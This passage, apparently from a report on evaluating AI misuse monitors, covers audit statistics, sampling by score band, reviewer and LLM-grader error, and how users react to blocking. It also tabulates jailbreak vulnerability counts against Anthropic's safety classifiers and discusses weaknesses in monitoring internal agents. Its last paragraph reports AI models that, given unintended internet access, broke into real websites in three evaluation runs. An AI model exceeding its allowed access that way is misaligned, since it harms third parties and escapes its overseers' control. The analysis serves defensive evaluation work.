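An audit that finds no harmful interactions still rules out very poor detection. By the 3/*n* limit, up to 0.03% of the unflagged interactions, or about 297, could be harmful. With 990 hits, the detection rate is therefore at least 77%. But if the monitor had missed 110 harmful interactions, for a detection rate of 90%, there would still be a one-in-three chance that the audit found none of them.

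Finding out whether the monitor beats a baseline takes less work than measuring its skill. Suppose a keyword list runs on the same traffic without blocking anything, and reviewers check every interaction that either one flags. If the list catches 400 harmful interactions and the monitor catches 990, the monitor leads by 590 however many both missed. The skill score does depend on those shared misses, because it divides the lead by the number of harmful interactions the list missed. The monitor's skill in detection is 590/600, or 0.98, if there were 1,000 harmful interactions, and 590/887, or 0.67, if there were 1,287.

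### Sampling by score band

Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on cases that scored just below the threshold. To correct for the uneven sampling, the evaluator weights each audited case by one divided by its chance of selection. If a missed case had a one in 20 chance of selection, it counts as 20 misses.

Suppose 8 of the monitor's 10 misses scored just below the threshold and the other 2 had middling scores. A typical audit might then look like this:

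| Score band | Unflagged interactions | Audited | Weight | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,020 | 4,510 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **989,020** | **10,010** | | **4** | **8** |

The estimated detection rate is 990/998, or 99.2%, close to the true 99%. A simple random audit of the same size would probably have found no misses.

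This design is weakest in the lowest band. A single miss found there would add 600 to the estimated number of misses and cut the estimated detection rate to 62%. Even if the audit finds none in 1,500 cases, the band could still contain 1,800 misses, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 35%, whereas the random audit that found no misses ruled out anything below 77%. Sampling near the threshold gives a good estimate of how many harmful cases scored just below it, but not of how many received very low scores, as a new type of harm is likely to. The operator can reserve more of the audit for low scores, or define the bands using a signal that doesn't come from the monitor, such as user complaints or a second classifier.

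### Errors in the labels

These calculations assume that the reviewer's verdict is correct. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless interactions harmful, they will report about 100 misses in the random audit of 10,000, when the real number is probably zero. Scaling that up to all unflagged interactions gives an estimate of 9,890 misses, so a monitor that catches 99% of harmful interactions appears to catch 9%.

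Subtracting the expected 100 errors leaves too much uncertainty, because the actual number would vary by about 20 either way, which scales up to about 2,000 misses. A second review of each apparent miss helps much more. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would wrongly count only about one harmless interaction as a miss. That is still ten times the expected number of real misses, and in practice reviewers tend to misjudge the same ambiguous cases.

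Precision is much less sensitive to reviewer error. If reviewers mislabel 1% of the harmful cases the monitor flags and 1% of the harmless ones, its measured precision is 9.8% instead of 9.0%. An operator can therefore trust a precision figure from ordinary reviewers but should have specialists confirm every reported miss. Adding known harmful cases to the review queue also shows how often reviewers overlook harm.

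Language models now do much of this labelling. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, had models write a marking scheme for each dangerous question and grade the answers against it. If the grader and the classifier tend to miss the same harmful content, the grader will record some of the classifier's misses as correct rejections. It won't do the same for a keyword list, which makes different mistakes, so the classifier's skill over the list may look higher than it is.

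### When users respond to the classifier

A classifier that blocks requests affects what users send next, unlike a rain forecast, which doesn't change the chance of rain. After a block, some users give up, some try again and some leave. Leave-one-dataset-out testing cannot capture this reaction.

The earlier example of repeat offenders shows how blocking distorts the baselines. Of the 1,000 harmful messages, 700 began a run of harmful messages from an account and 300 continued one. Suppose each run came from a different account, and the operator now suspends every account the monitor flags. The monitor stops 693 of the 700 runs at the first message, and the other 7 together produce about 2 more harmful messages.

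| | Before suspensions | With suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that send harmful messages | 700 | 700 |
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 702 |
| Base rate | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Harmful messages caught by repeating the last verdict | 300 | 2 |
| Monitor's detection rate | 99% | 99% |
| Monitor's precision | 9.0% | 6.5% |

The monitor's precision falls even though it works as well as before and just as many people attempt misuse. A base rate measured before the suspensions is now too high, and so are any probabilities the developer calibrated with it. Persistence now seems useless only because the monitor removes the accounts on which that baseline would have worked.

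Blocking messages without suspending accounts may have the opposite effect. Users who try again make runs longer, so persistence becomes a stronger baseline and an unchanged monitor shows less skill against it.

Evaluators can limit these distortions by estimating the base rate from a recent period that ended before the one they are scoring, and by counting accounts as well as messages. They can also run the classifier in the background, recording what it would have flagged without acting on it. This allows a fair comparison with persistence but doesn't show how users will react once blocking begins. Evaluators could measure that reaction by leaving a random group of accounts unblocked after launch, but this would mean knowingly allowing some misuse, which an operator might accept for spam but probably not for biological weapons.

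### What developers publish

The most detailed live figures here come from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates on real traffic for four successive systems and the results of attempts to break them. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. We calculated the ranges.

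| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts (95% range) | Refusals, live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading prompt and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

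The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between rounds. The evidence that the final system costs much less to run is far stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

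The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reported for the original version. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.38% is the increase in refusals on 5,000 random conversations (19 conversations), while the 0.05% is a share of individual queries. In the paper's own tests, the final system's refusal rate was about a third lower than the previous generation's, at 0.050% compared with 0.073%.

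Anthropic's announcement described the 0.05% as a rate for harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of *all* queries that the system would have refused while it ran in the background for a month. The system flagged 500 queries per million, so its false alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%. Its precision could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on how many of those 500 were harmful. The main text gives neither a precision nor a detection rate for live traffic.

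The cascade would make an audit easier. Of every million queries, its probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, which cleared all but 500. Auditors could sample from these cleared queries, which the probe had already flagged as suspicious, but they would also have to sample the 94.5% of traffic that the probe let through.

Evidence about how a company monitors its internal AI agents is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, and an appendix describes how the company monitors its internal use of them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was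 also that the risk was low, and they gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

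Anthropic disclosed a failure that illustrates the problem of unseen misses. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and broke into real websites in three of them. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. A random audit of 10,000 of those runs would have found 0.2 break-ins on average, but reviewers checking for internet access could have discovered the fault from a single run.
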